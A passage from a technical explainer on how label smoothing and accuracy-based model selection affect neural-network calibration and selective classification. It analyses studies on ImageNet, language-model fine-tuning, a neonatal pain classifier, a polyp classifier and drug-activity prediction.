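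The tight clusters discard some information. Without smoothing, the features showed how much a particular poodle resembled a tench (a fish), but with smoothing this information almost disappeared. This matters when a second network, the student, learns from the probabilities of the first, the teacher. On handwritten digits, replacing dropout with smoothing made the teacher more accurate but its full list of probabilities less informative. The teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%, while the teacher trained with smoothing had an error of 0.59% and its student 0.91%.

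### Choosing the smoothing by accuracy

A search that selects by accuracy can easily choose too much smoothing because it doesn't measure calibration. In the student-teacher experiments of Müller and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 kept improving as ε rose to 0.6. At that value, the target for the labelled class is only 0.46. If such a network is right on 93% of new images and reports the softened probabilities, its average confidence is about 0.43 and its ECE is about 50%.

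The best value of ε for accuracy differs from the best value for calibration because the two depend on different things. Smoothing affects accuracy only through what the network learns, for example by making it fit mislabelled examples less closely. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) analyses training sets with some wrong labels and predicts that a single value of ε gives the best performance on new data. The best value for calibration depends on how overconfident the network would be without smoothing, which in turn depends on the number of epochs, the weight decay and the size of the network. Training for fewer epochs with the same ε may therefore make the network underconfident with little change in accuracy.

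Horowitz and Gal compared ordinary and softened targets on eleven image, text and tabular tasks. They tried only ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 and chose between them by validation log loss, so their search was less likely to pick extreme values than one based on accuracy. Accuracy rose on ten tasks, while ECE fell on eight and rose on three. The table shows six of the tasks, with the result for ordinary targets first.

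| Task | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.7% → 94.6% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 0.207 → 0.229 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 95.1% → 95.3% | 2.8% → 1.6% | 0.197 → 0.184 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.3% → 75.2% | 5.9% → 1.4% | 0.878 → 0.897 |
| Newsgroup posts | 76.9% → 83.2% | 5.7% → 2.3% | 0.813 → 0.641 |
| Forest types (Covertype) | 90.4% → 90.6% | 1.1% → 3.2% | 0.252 → 0.277 |
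| Amazon reviews, two classes | 91.7% → 91.8% | 3.1% → 4.2% | 0.225 → 0.223 |

The three tasks on which ECE rose all had accuracy above 90% and ECE of about 3% or less before smoothing, so there was little overconfidence to remove. The first row is the clearest example of tuning that raises accuracy but harms the confidence scores. Its ECE rose by 1.5 points on 10,000 test images, averaged over four runs, which is more than noise would explain.

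On CIFAR-100, ECE fell by three quarters but log loss rose slightly. Unlike ECE, log loss also depends on the probability the network gives the true class when it ranks another class first. Smoothing trains the network to give all wrong classes equal probability, which may leave the true class with too little when the network's prediction is wrong.

### Why one temperature cannot undo smoothing

If a network reported the softened probabilities exactly, anyone who knew ε could recover the true ones:

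$$p_k = \frac{q_k - \varepsilon/K}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Temperature scaling instead multiplies all the logits by the same number. The table shows the multiplier each score would need in a two-class problem with ε = 0.2, and the result of using 1.40 for all of them.

| Reported score | True probability | Multiplier needed | Score after multiplying by 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.625 | 1.26 | 0.638 |
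| 0.80 | 0.875 | 1.40 | 0.874 |
| 0.88 | 0.975 | 1.84 | 0.942 |

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.625 requires raising the logit from 0.41 to 0.51, while going from 0.88 to 0.975 requires raising it from 1.99 to 3.66. The required logit multiplier grows without limit as the reported score approaches its ceiling of 0.90. A single temperature multiplies every logit by the same amount, so it makes the less certain answers slightly overconfident and leaves the most certain ones underconfident, here by about three points.

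The exact formula isn't a practical remedy either. A real network sometimes exceeds its ceiling on new inputs, and the formula would then turn a reported 0.93 into a probability of 1.04. The network may also be overconfident on some inputs despite the smoothing, and the formula would make that overconfidence worse.

The mismatch may explain part of the translation model's higher log loss, though the information lost in the tight clusters probably contributes. After temperature scaling, the smoothed network also had a higher ECE than the ordinary one in at least eight of Horowitz and Gal's eleven tasks.

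### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Besides estimating how often answers are right, confidence scores can be used to decide which answers to accept. A hospital might accept a model's most confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. This is called selective classification, and it works well if right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, even if all the scores are too high or too low.

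Label smoothing can make confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though in theory the softened probabilities keep the true order. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found this in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a third network that labels every pixel of a street scene, changing only ε between runs. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate over all answers but raised it among the most confident ones, and more so at higher ε. When they required an error rate of at most 1% on accepted ImageNet answers, the smoothed classifiers could accept almost none. In one street scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

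In a harder test, they mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth of the answers, 9,088 in all.

| ε | Wrong answers on photographs | Wrong answers on sketches | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Even here, smoothing lowered the error rate over the full set of images, so a search for the highest accuracy would have selected a smoothed network. But smoothing with ε = 0.1 nearly tripled the errors among the answers a user would trust most.

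Xia and colleagues explain this by how smoothing changes each training step. Log loss pushes the logit of class k up at a rate of p_k − q_k, the true probability minus the reported one. With softened targets the push is weaker by

$$\varepsilon\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Suppose an ImageNet network gives two answers at 95% confidence, but the true probability is 0.95 for one and 0.40 for the other. At ε = 0.1, smoothing reduces the upward push on the winning logit by 0.095 in the first case and 0.040 in the second, so the reduction is more than twice as large for the trustworthy answer. This matters because real networks fit some inputs much better than others. It would not matter if the network fitted the softened probabilities perfectly everywhere.

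Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, reach a similar conclusion by rewriting the loss. Label smoothing is equivalent to adding

$$\varepsilon\,(z_{\text{true}} - \bar z)$$

to the ordinary log loss, where z_true is the logit of the labelled class and z̄ is the average of all the logits. If the network's answer is right, this term reduces the lead of the winning class. If the answer is wrong, it lowers the logit of the true class and does nothing to single out the wrong class that is winning. Zhou and colleagues say that this reinforces mistakes. That is a little too strong for the loss as a whole, because the log loss still pushes the true class up whenever its probability is below the softened target. Smoothing weakens the correction of a mistake without reversing it.

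The proposed remedy penalises the highest logit instead of the true class's logit. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy was 74.2% with ordinary targets, 75.9% with label smoothing and 76.1% with the new penalty. Keeping only the part of the smoothing term that acts on wrong answers reduced accuracy to 73.6%. These accuracy figures support the account of how smoothing treats mistakes, but they don't show whether the new penalty improves ECE.

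Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order can't repair the ranking. Xia and colleagues found that in their smoothed network, wrong answers had a higher top logit than right answers with the same confidence score. To use this difference, they divided the logits by their overall size and ranked answers by the result, which recovered most of what smoothing had lost. In networks trained with ordinary targets, the difference hardly exists and the adjustment had little effect.

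They also note that public collections of image models often use training recipes optimised for accuracy, and that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention it. Anyone who downloads such a model may therefore get poor rankings without knowing why.

### Smoothing in language models

A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which can contain more than 200,000 words and word fragments. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) examines the effect of fine-tuning such a model, which means training it further on examples of instructions and good responses. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the fine-tuned models were visibly more overconfident than the originals.

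They then fine-tuned three models on three sets of instructions, each time with ordinary targets and with ε = 0.1. ECE on MMLU fell in all nine comparisons, while accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.1 points. These are the results for one set of instructions, Tulu3:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% → 60.3% | 9.6% → 2.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% → 64.6% | 5.0% → 1.2% |
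| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% → 53.1% | 34.1% → 2.0% |

For LLaMA3-8B, smoothing slightly lowered MMLU accuracy with all three sets of instructions. A search for the highest MMLU accuracy would have turned smoothing off, leaving ECE roughly 1.5 to 4 times as high as with smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of search would have turned smoothing on and raised ECE.

Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Among LLaMA3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, it improved calibration less the smaller the model was. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to limits on the size of the logits. To give one entry a probability of 0.9 when all the others are equal, its logit has to exceed theirs by 12.6 with a vocabulary of 32,000 and by 14.7 with 256,000. They prove that the upper limit on how concentrated a network's probabilities can be is lower when its last layer receives fewer features,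 if the weights and features stay within fixed bounds. Such a model is less able to become overconfident, so smoothing has less overconfidence to correct. If the model is already underconfident, smoothing can't help, because it only pulls the probabilities towards an even split.

Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this pattern. It is small and has a very large vocabulary, yet it improved more than any other model. The paper attributes this to a built-in cap on the model's logits. But a cap should make high confidence harder to reach, so the theory seems incomplete.

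### Mixup and smoothing that varies by example

Mixup also softens the targets, but it blends the inputs too. It might add 70% of a cat picture to 30% of a dog picture, pixel by pixel, and set the targets to 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The targets then match the proportions in the blended picture, whereas label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small share. Mixup's measured effects resemble those of label smoothing. Horowitz and Gal cite a 2019 study by Thulasidasan and colleagues in which mixup improved calibration, while Xia and colleagues cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which it made wrong answers harder to reject. Many ImageNet recipes use both methods, so it is difficult to attribute a model's confidence scores to either one.

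Some newer methods try to keep the benefit of smoothing without the underconfidence. Label relaxation, which *probly* includes in its benchmark, assigns zero loss to any prediction that gives the labelled class a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the loss is zero at a confidence of either 0.90 or 0.99, so training doesn't reward larger logits beyond 0.90, but it doesn't lower a justified 0.99 either.

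Other methods choose a separate ε for each training example. Bahavan and colleagues estimate the network's confidence on an example from the size of the features that enter the last layer, because the usual confidence scores are nearly all close to 1 during training. They then set

$$\varepsilon_i = 2\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta\, g_i\, n_i)$$

where n_i is the size of the features in standard deviations from the recent average, β controls how strongly ε reacts to it, and g_i is +1 or −1. At the β = 4 that they used, an example one standard deviation above average gets almost twice the usual smoothing if g_i is +1, and one standard deviation below average gets almost none. A small additional network sets g_i to −1 for examples on which it judges the classifier to be underconfident, and this reverses the pattern.

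| Dataset | Network | ECE with fixed ε | ECE with ε per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-101 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, at 79.6% instead of 79.7%. ECE improved in four of the six cases, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where fixed smoothing is most likely to cause underconfidence. On photographs of aircraft types, a vision transformer's ECE fell from 20.5% to 12.4%, but that comparison is based on one run.

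The result depends on how well the method identifies which examples need more smoothing. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tried a simpler signal, the entropy of the model's own predictions, and used the softened labels to fit a temperature rather than to train the network. The results were inconsistent, with an ECE of 8.6% on the language model DeBERTa-v3. According to the paper, this is probably because entropy is a poor guide when a model is strongly confident about nearly everything.

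## An original and a tuned model compared: the neonatal pain network

Newborns can't say that they are in pain, so hospital staff judge it from their faces and movements. The Neonatal Convolutional Neural Network (N-CNN), published in 2019, was the first deep network designed to do this from photographs, and it is small enough to run on a phone or a bedside device. In *Revisiting N-CNN for Clinical Practice*, Ferreira, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tuned its training settings without changing its layers, apart from a small adjustment at the output. They measured the calibration of both the original and the tuned model.

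### The data and the search

The photographs came from two collections. iCOPE has 60 images labelled "pain" and 63 labelled "no pain", from 26 newborns. UNIFESP has 164 labelled "pain" and 196 labelled "no pain", from 30 newborns. Together they have 483 images of 56 newborns, and 46% of the images are labelled "pain". Ferreira and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation and kept all the images of a newborn in the same fold, so no network was tested on a baby it had been trained on. They also made 20 altered copies of each training image by shifting, rotating or zooming it, or changing its brightness.

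The original network had a single output with a sigmoid. This was replaced with two outputs and a softmax, which can express the same probabilities, so that label smoothing could be applied. The network's answer is "pain" if the probability of pain is above 0.5.

The selection metric was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "pain" answers that are right) and recall (the share of pain images that the network detects):

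$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The search varied one setting at a time and left the others at their original values, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and 100 epochs. The original model had an F1 score of 74.10%. Like accuracy, F1 depends only on which side of 0.5 each score falls, so it does not measure calibration.

| Setting | Values tried | Best value | F1 |
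|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 64, 120, 224 | 120 | 74.10% |
| Optimiser | Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop, SGD | RMSprop | 74.10% |
| Epochs | 50 to 120 | 120 | 77.09% |
| Label smoothing | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, pain-scale targets | 0.3 | 78.31% |
| Learning-rate schedule | Step, exponential, cosine annealing | Cosine annealing | 74.94% |

The tuned model combines the three changes that raised F1: 120 epochs, smoothing of 0.3 and cosine annealing. Their separate gains add up to 8.0 points, but together they raised F1 by only 5.6. Either their effects partly overlap or some of the separate gains were due to chance.

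The pain-scale targets were a form of smoothing designed for this task. Each UNIFESP image has a score from 0 to 5 for the number of pain-related facial actions it shows, and a score of 3 or more indicates pain. Ferreira and colleagues turned a score of n into a target of σ(n − 2.5), which is 0.62 for a score of 3 and 0.92 for a score of 5. A network trained on these targets matched the original F1 of 74.10% without training on any iCOPE images, which were left out because they have no such scores.

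### Better answers, worse confidence scores

| Measure | Original | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.69% | 82.97% |
| F1 | 74.10% | 79.74% |
| Precision | 83.17% | 85.63% |
| Recall | 68.96% | 75.43% |
| ECE | 0.035 | 0.091 |

The gain in accuracy means that the tuned model classified about 21 more of the 483 images correctly, and the gain in recall means that it identified about 14 more of the 224 pain images. Ferreira and colleagues report that all four improvements in classification are statistically significant. But ECE, which they calculated for the class "pain" with ten bins of equal width, rose to 2.6 times its original value.

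The tuned model's calibration curve is S-shaped. Fewer than 10% of images with a pain score of around 0.2 actually showed pain, while nearly all of those with a score of around 0.8 did. The paper describes this as overestimation at the low end and underestimation at the high end. Both are underconfidence in the predicted class. For example, a pain score of 0.2 means the model predicts "no pain" with a confidence of 0.8, and that prediction was right more than 90% of the time. Tuning therefore made this network underconfident, whereas the modern image networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident.

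Ferreira and colleagues also mapped which parts of each photograph influenced the answer. In their examples, the tuned network relied more on the baby's face and ignored distractions such as clothing. Someone who checked only the accuracy and these maps would have concluded the tuned model was better in every respect.

### What smoothing alone would do

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the loss of very confident predictions to label smoothing. They don't calculate how large its effect should be, though one can do so from the softened-target formula.

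The calculation depends on what a smoothing value of 0.3 means. In PyTorch, a software library, it means mixing 70% of the original label with 30% of an even split between the two classes, which gives targets of 0.85 and 0.15. The group's code page, *AI Assessment of Pain in Newborns*, shows that they trained with PyTorch, so they probably used this convention. Some programmers instead move the whole 0.3 to the other class, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3. That would keep most scores between 0.3 and 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with a calibration curve that has predictions around 0.2 and 0.8.

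Under the PyTorch convention, a perfectly trained network facing a true pain probability of p reports

$$q = 0.7\,p + 0.15$$

Smoothing alone would make a reported 0.2 correspond to a true probability of 7%, and a reported 0.8 to 93%. The observed frequencies were "less than 10%" and "almost all" respectively, so both ends of the S-curve are about where smoothing would put them.

For the tuned model, with accuracy 0.8297, the ECE formula from the previous section, ε(A − 1/K), gives 0.3 × (0.8297 − 0.5), or 0.099. The measured ECE was 0.091. The table applies the formula to all three smoothing values in the search, assuming 83% accuracy for each.

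| Smoothing | Range of possible scores | Predicted ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.165 |

At 0.1, smoothing would have done about a third of the damage.

The other two changes are unlikely causes. Training for longer and lowering the learning rate to zero both tend to make a network overconfident, so they would have pushed the scores the other way. Any such effect might explain why the measured ECE is slightly below the predicted one, but so could chance.

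Smoothing probably did harm here because the original pain network had little overconfidence to remove. In every run, Ferreira and colleagues kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest test loss, a rule that would have discarded the most overconfident versions of the original network.

### What the scores mean at the bedside

Ferreira and colleagues give an example of how a hospital might use the scores. Staff should act immediately on a pain score of 90%, because the baby really has a 90% chance of being in pain, and should look more closely at a baby who scores 60%. The tuned model would almost never give a score of 90%. Under the formula above, a baby with a 90% chance of being in pain scores 78%, and a baby who is certainly in pain scores only 85%.

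The practical effect depends on the threshold:

| Staff act if the score exceeds | Actual risk at that score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | Needless checks on babies with a risk of 7% to 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.8 | 93% | No action for babies with a risk of 80% to 93% |
| 0.9 | Above the ceiling | Almost no action at all |

A threshold of 0.2 is right if missing a baby in pain is four times as bad as a needless check, which is plausible in a neonatal ward. The distortion only wastes staff time at that threshold, but at 0.8 it leaves more babies untreated. The tuned model is more accurate at a threshold of 0.5, where smoothing doesn't change the decision, but the published figures don't show whether it would also make better decisions at 0.2 or 0.8.

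The group has since addressed calibration in *Barriers and Pathways to Clinical Translation of AI* (Ferreira, Carlini and colleagues, 2026). They argue that predictive performance alone isn't enough for clinical use, and propose monitoring ECE and the Brier score across hospitals and over time.

### How far to trust the comparison

The study measured calibration only for the original model and for the model with all three changes, so no experiment isolates the effect of smoothing. The evidence that smoothing caused the error comes from the calculation and the direction of the error. Retraining the tuned model with ordinary targets would show whether smoothing was responsible, and would take little compute for such a small network.

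Another problem is that the test images influenced the choice of model. Ferreira and colleagues picked checkpoints by test loss and settings by F1 on the test folds, and they describe no separate test set. The code on their page divides each fold only into training and test images. So part of the gain in F1 is probably luck on these particular photographs. The 3-point gain from training for 120 epochs instead of 100 looks especially doubtful. With a constant learning rate, the extra epochs can change the selected checkpoint only if the lowest test loss comes after epoch 100. Otherwise, the gain must come from random differences between runs.

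Selecting checkpoints by test loss also affects the ECEs. Log loss with ordinary targets favours calibrated scores, so this selection probably made the original model look better calibrated than it would on new babies. The effect on the tuned model depends on which targets were used in the test loss. If they were the softened ones, the selection favoured checkpoints whose scores were close to the softened probabilities, which reinforced the underconfidence.

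There are also no error bars on the ECEs, and a test set of 483 images is small. As explained earlier, even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero because of chance. If the 483 scores were spread evenly over the ten bins, with about 48 in each, the average chance gap would be

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{48}} \approx 0.046$$

where 0.40 is the average of √(p(1−p)) over the bins. If 30% of the scores fell in each of the two outermost bins, it would be 0.037. A perfectly calibrated model would thus have an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 on these data. (This assumes that Ferreira and colleagues pooled the predictions from all ten folds. With only 48 images per fold, chance alone would push the average ECE above 0.1, more than either model scored, so they almost certainly did.)

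The original model's ECE of 0.035 is therefore no higher than we would expect from a perfectly calibrated model. Its true calibration error could be close to zero or a few percentage points, so the paper's ratio of "approximately three times" is very uncertain. The tuned model's 0.091 is harder to attribute to chance. With evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated model's ECE would vary by about 0.011 from one test set to another, and 0.091 is about four times that amount above the expected 0.046.

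That comparison treats the images as independent, but there are about nine photographs of each newborn, and pictures of the same face tend to be right or wrong together. If this halved the effective number of images, the chance level would rise to about 0.065, and 0.091 would be less extreme. In that case, the shape of the curve is better evidence than the ECE. Chance would push some bins up and others down, whereas the tuned model's scores are too close to 0.5 at both ends, by about the amount the smoothing formula predicts.

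### The same change in a polyp classifier

Label smoothing had the opposite effect in another small medical study. In *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing*, Wei, Torresani and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet to distinguish two types of colorectal polyp in microscope images, using 2,175 images for training and 977 for testing. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of one type gets a higher score for that type than a randomly chosen image of the other. Over ten runs, ordinary label smoothing raised the average AUC from 84.7% to 85.6% and lowered ECE from 8.9% to 3.2%.

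The likely reason is that the polyp network started out much worse calibrated than the pain network. Without smoothing, its ECE fell at first but began to rise after about 30 epochs. Wei and colleagues attribute the rise to overfitting, which label smoothing counteracts. The standard deviation of ECE between runs was 1.4 points without smoothing and 0.6 with it, so a drop of 5.7 points is well beyond random variation in training.

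However, this result is a best case, because Wei and colleagues reported the smoothing strength with the lowest ECE among those that improved AUC on the test images. A search that looked only at AUC might have chosen a different strength. Smoothing improved both measures over only part of the range of strengths they tried.

Liu and Hassanpour (2026), in *SCALE*, repeated the experiment on the same images and got nearly the same result. AUC rose from 84.5% to 85.4%, and ECE fell from 9.1% to 3.4%. Hassanpour also co-wrote the original study, so the replication isn't fully independent.

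They also tested eight large pretrained networks on the polyp images, keeping the pretrained weights fixed and training only a final linear layer. Without smoothing, the average ECE was 0.035, the same as for the original pain network. With smoothing of 0.1, it fell slightly to 0.030, and AUC stayed at 90.4%. This fits the calculation for the pain network, in which smoothing of 0.1 causes an ECE of only about 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance on a test set of this size.

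The calibration error was much larger on difficult images than overall. Seven pathologists had labelled every polyp, and on the 164 test images where they split four to three, the average ECE without smoothing was 0.191. Chance accounts for much of that, perhaps 0.1, because so few images were divided among 15 bins, but the same pattern appeared in all eight networks. Smoothing reduced the ECE on these images to 0.151.

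### Accuracy that outgrows the confidence

A model can also become underconfident when its accuracy rises but training still holds its confidence down. Ocak and Çatak (2026), in *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, trained a network to sort 3,746 X-rays into normal bone, benign lesions and malignant lesions. They compared whole X-rays with images cropped around the lesion, using the same architecture and training recipe for both. They changed the input rather than a hyperparameter, but the comparison still shows what happens to calibration when accuracy improves a lot under a fixed recipe.

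| Input | Balanced accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 80.5% | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| Cropped X-ray | 93.9% | 0.26 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the three classes. (The gain may not carry over fully to new patients, because radiologists had marked the lesions by hand before the cropping.)

The recipe combined focal loss, label smoothing of 0.05 and two methods that blend training images, all of which limit confidence. Ordinary accuracy with cropping was 96%, so if the model was underconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.26 means that its average confidence was about 70%. This is consistent with the paper's examples, in which correctly classified malignant lesions had confidences between 64% and 71%. In the folds that Ocak and Çatak inspected for mistakes, no wrong answer had a confidence above 78%.

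The simpler explanation for the better model's higher ECE is that cropping made its answers much more accurate, while the recipe kept its confidence scores from rising as far. The same thing happened in the two-bell-curve example, where the model became underconfident when its expertise rose and its norm stayed at 2. Ocak and Çatak call the higher ECE counterintuitive and suggest instead that ECE is unreliable when some classes are much rarer than others. The low confidence of the wrong answers helps in deciding which X-rays a doctor should check, but a reported confidence of 70% is still a poor estimate of how often the model is right.

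Dropout can have a similar effect. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) varied one network's dropout rate and found an ECE of 0.022 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.138 at 0.5. Averaging 100 predictions with dropout switched on left accuracy unchanged but raised ECE from 0.050 to 0.076. The paper's explanation is that the averaged probabilities were closer to an even split.

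Tuning doesn't always harm calibration in applied work. *Classification of imbalanced data using machine learning algorithms* (2023) used a grid search to tune several kinds of model that predict kidney transplant failure in Ethiopia, including a neural network. After tuning, the calibration plot moved closer to the diagonal, and the neural network's Brier score improved to 0.063. The plot is the more direct evidence of better calibration, because the Brier score can improve just from better separation of the classes. However, the paper doesn't give an ECE to show how much calibration improved.

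## Choosing the winner by accuracy or by another metric

The search that tuned the neonatal pain network chose settings only by F1, so we can't tell from it which settings would have won under another metric. To isolate the effect of the metric, researchers have to train one set of candidates and then pick a winner from it by each of several metrics. Friesacher, Engkvist and colleagues (2025) did this in *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, with networks that predict whether a chemical compound will act on a given protein.

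### One grid of settings, four winners

Drug developers use such predictions to decide which compounds to test in the laboratory, so calibration matters. The data came from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity, and covered three proteins. CYP3A4 helps the body break down drugs, MAO-A is a target of drugs for behavioural and neurological disorders, and blocking hERG can cause severe heart problems.

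| Protein | Compounds | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | 7,619 | 25% |
| MAO-A | 2,917 | 26% |
| hERG | 9,558 | 8% |

Friesacher and colleagues grouped chemically similar compounds and assigned each whole group to one of five folds. They used three folds for training, one for validation and one for testing. The validation and test compounds were therefore unlike the training compounds, as they would be in a real search for new drugs.

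The network had one hidden layer. The grid combined five learning rates, 14 hidden layer sizes, five strengths of weight decay and seven dropout rates, for a total of 2,450 combinations. For each combination, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and averaged the validation results. They then picked four winners for each protein, one each by accuracy, AUC, log loss and a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. AUC measures how well the scores rank active compounds above inactive ones, and like accuracy, it stays the same if all the logits double.

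The table shows the ordinary ECE of each winner on the test compounds, for the class "active" and averaged over the ten networks.

| Protein | Accuracy winner | AUC winner | Log-loss winner | Calibration winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | 0.149 | 0.180 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| MAO-A | 0.221 | 0.238 | 0.170 | 0.100 |
| hERG | 0.103 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.033 |

The accuracy winner had twice the log-loss winner's ECE on CYP3A4, 1.3 times on MAO-A and 3.6 times on hERG. The CYP3A4 result is reliable, since the ten networks differed by less than 0.01. The hERG result is shaky because the standard deviation for the accuracy winner was 0.099, almost as large as the average, so a few of the ten networks must have been far worse than the rest.

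### Overfitting rather than a trade-off

The models chosen for accuracy had poor confidence scores and were also worse at separating active from inactive compounds, as measured by AUC on the test compounds.

| Protein | Accuracy winner | AUC winner | Log-loss winner | Calibration winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.798 | 0.787 |
| MAO-A | 0.708 | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.746 |
| hERG | 0.693 | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.774 |

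Even someone who cared only about AUC would have done better to select by log loss, for all three proteins. (The gap between the accuracy and log-loss winners on MAO-A is small compared with the variation between networks, but the other two are not.)

The results on the training compounds explain why.

| Protein | Winner | Training AUC | Training Brier score | Test Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
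| CYP3A4 | Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| CYP3A4 | Log loss | 0.9967 | 0.030 | 0.151 |
| MAO-A | Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0.004 | 0.239 |
| MAO-A | Log loss | 0.9996 | 0.008 | 0.212 |
| hERG | Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.079 |
| hERG | Log loss | 0.9994 | 0.006 | 0.054 |

The models selected by accuracy had fitted their training compounds almost perfectly. On CYP3A4, the model selected by log loss had a training Brier score 15 times as high but a better score on new compounds. Friesacher and colleagues conclude that selecting by accuracy or AUC led to more overfitting, and suggest that the calibration part of log loss protects against it. Log loss on the validation compounds penalises the inflated logits that come with memorising the training data, while accuracy and AUC do not.

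The two networks chosen for accuracy gave worse probability forecasts than a constant guess would have. If the test fold has the usual share of active compounds, giving every compound that share as its score would earn a Brier score of about 0.19 on MAO-A and 0.073 on hERG. Both networks scored worse than that, even though they ranked compounds much better than chance.

The log-loss winner on MAO-A also scored worse than the constant forecast. MAO-A has the fewest compounds, with fewer than 600 in the validation fold, and the log-loss winner overfitted nearly as badly as the accuracy winner. The calibration winner fitted its training data less closely and did better on every test measure. But selecting by calibration error alone is risky, because a network that gave every hERG compound the same 8% score would look perfect by that measure. On hERG, the calibration winner ranked compounds less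 well than the log-loss winner.

The tables don't include test accuracy, so the networks chosen for accuracy may still have given more correct answers at the 0.5 threshold. The ten networks in each average share the same division into folds, so the standard deviations don't show how much the results depend on which compounds are in the test fold. Friesacher and colleagues note that their networks are small and that larger ones might behave differently, though they tried up to four layers without a significant improvement.

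### What Platt scaling repaired

They then applied Platt scaling to each winner, fitting it on the validation compounds.

| Protein | Winner | ECE before → after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP3A4 | Accuracy | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.154 |
| CYP3A4 | Log loss | 0.070 → 0.037 | 0.147 |
| MAO-A | Accuracy | 0.221 → 0.054 | 0.188 |
| MAO-A | Log loss | 0.170 → 0.047 | 0.184 |
| hERG | Accuracy | 0.103 → 0.009 | 0.059 |
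| hERG | Log loss | 0.029 → 0.015 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling removed nearly all of the difference in ECE. On CYP3A4, both winners ended at 0.037, slightly above the roughly 0.03 that chance alone would produce with ten bins and a test fold of this size. But the accuracy winners kept their higher Brier scores, because Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the compounds. On hERG, the accuracy winner ended with the lower ECE, so someone who compared only the recalibrated ECEs would pick it, even though its AUC was still 0.693 against the other winner's 0.806.

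Averaging the predictions of 50 networks with the same settings helped less. It lowered the accuracy winner's ECE on MAO-A from 0.221 to 0.139 but left the log-loss winner's at 0.17. Friesacher and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The more likely one seems to be that such small networks all end up with similar predictions, so the average hardly differs from any one of them. They also suspect that averaging helps only if the individual networks are overconfident, but that doesn't explain the MAO-A result very well, since a network with an ECE of 0.17 that has memorised its training data is almost certainly overconfident.

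### Why accuracy is a coarse selector

Accuracy records only whether each answer is right, which is very little information per validation case. If two candidates disagree on a share d of n validation cases, and their true accuracies are close, the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If two candidates are tested on 583 compounds, a fifth of the MAO-A data, and disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.3 percentage points. A candidate that is truly one point better would then lose the comparison more than one time in five. The problem is worse when one class is rare. On hERG, a network that called every compound inactive would be 92% accurate, so a useless network can score almost as well as a good one.

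Log loss uses the size of every score. Of the two calibrated classifiers from earlier, one gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, and the other gives half its answers a confidence of 0.99 and half 0.61. If their answers are the same, they tie on accuracy however large the validation set is. Their log losses differ by 0.14 on average, and with 100 validation cases the standard deviation of that difference is 0.04, so choosing by log loss would nearly always pick the better one.

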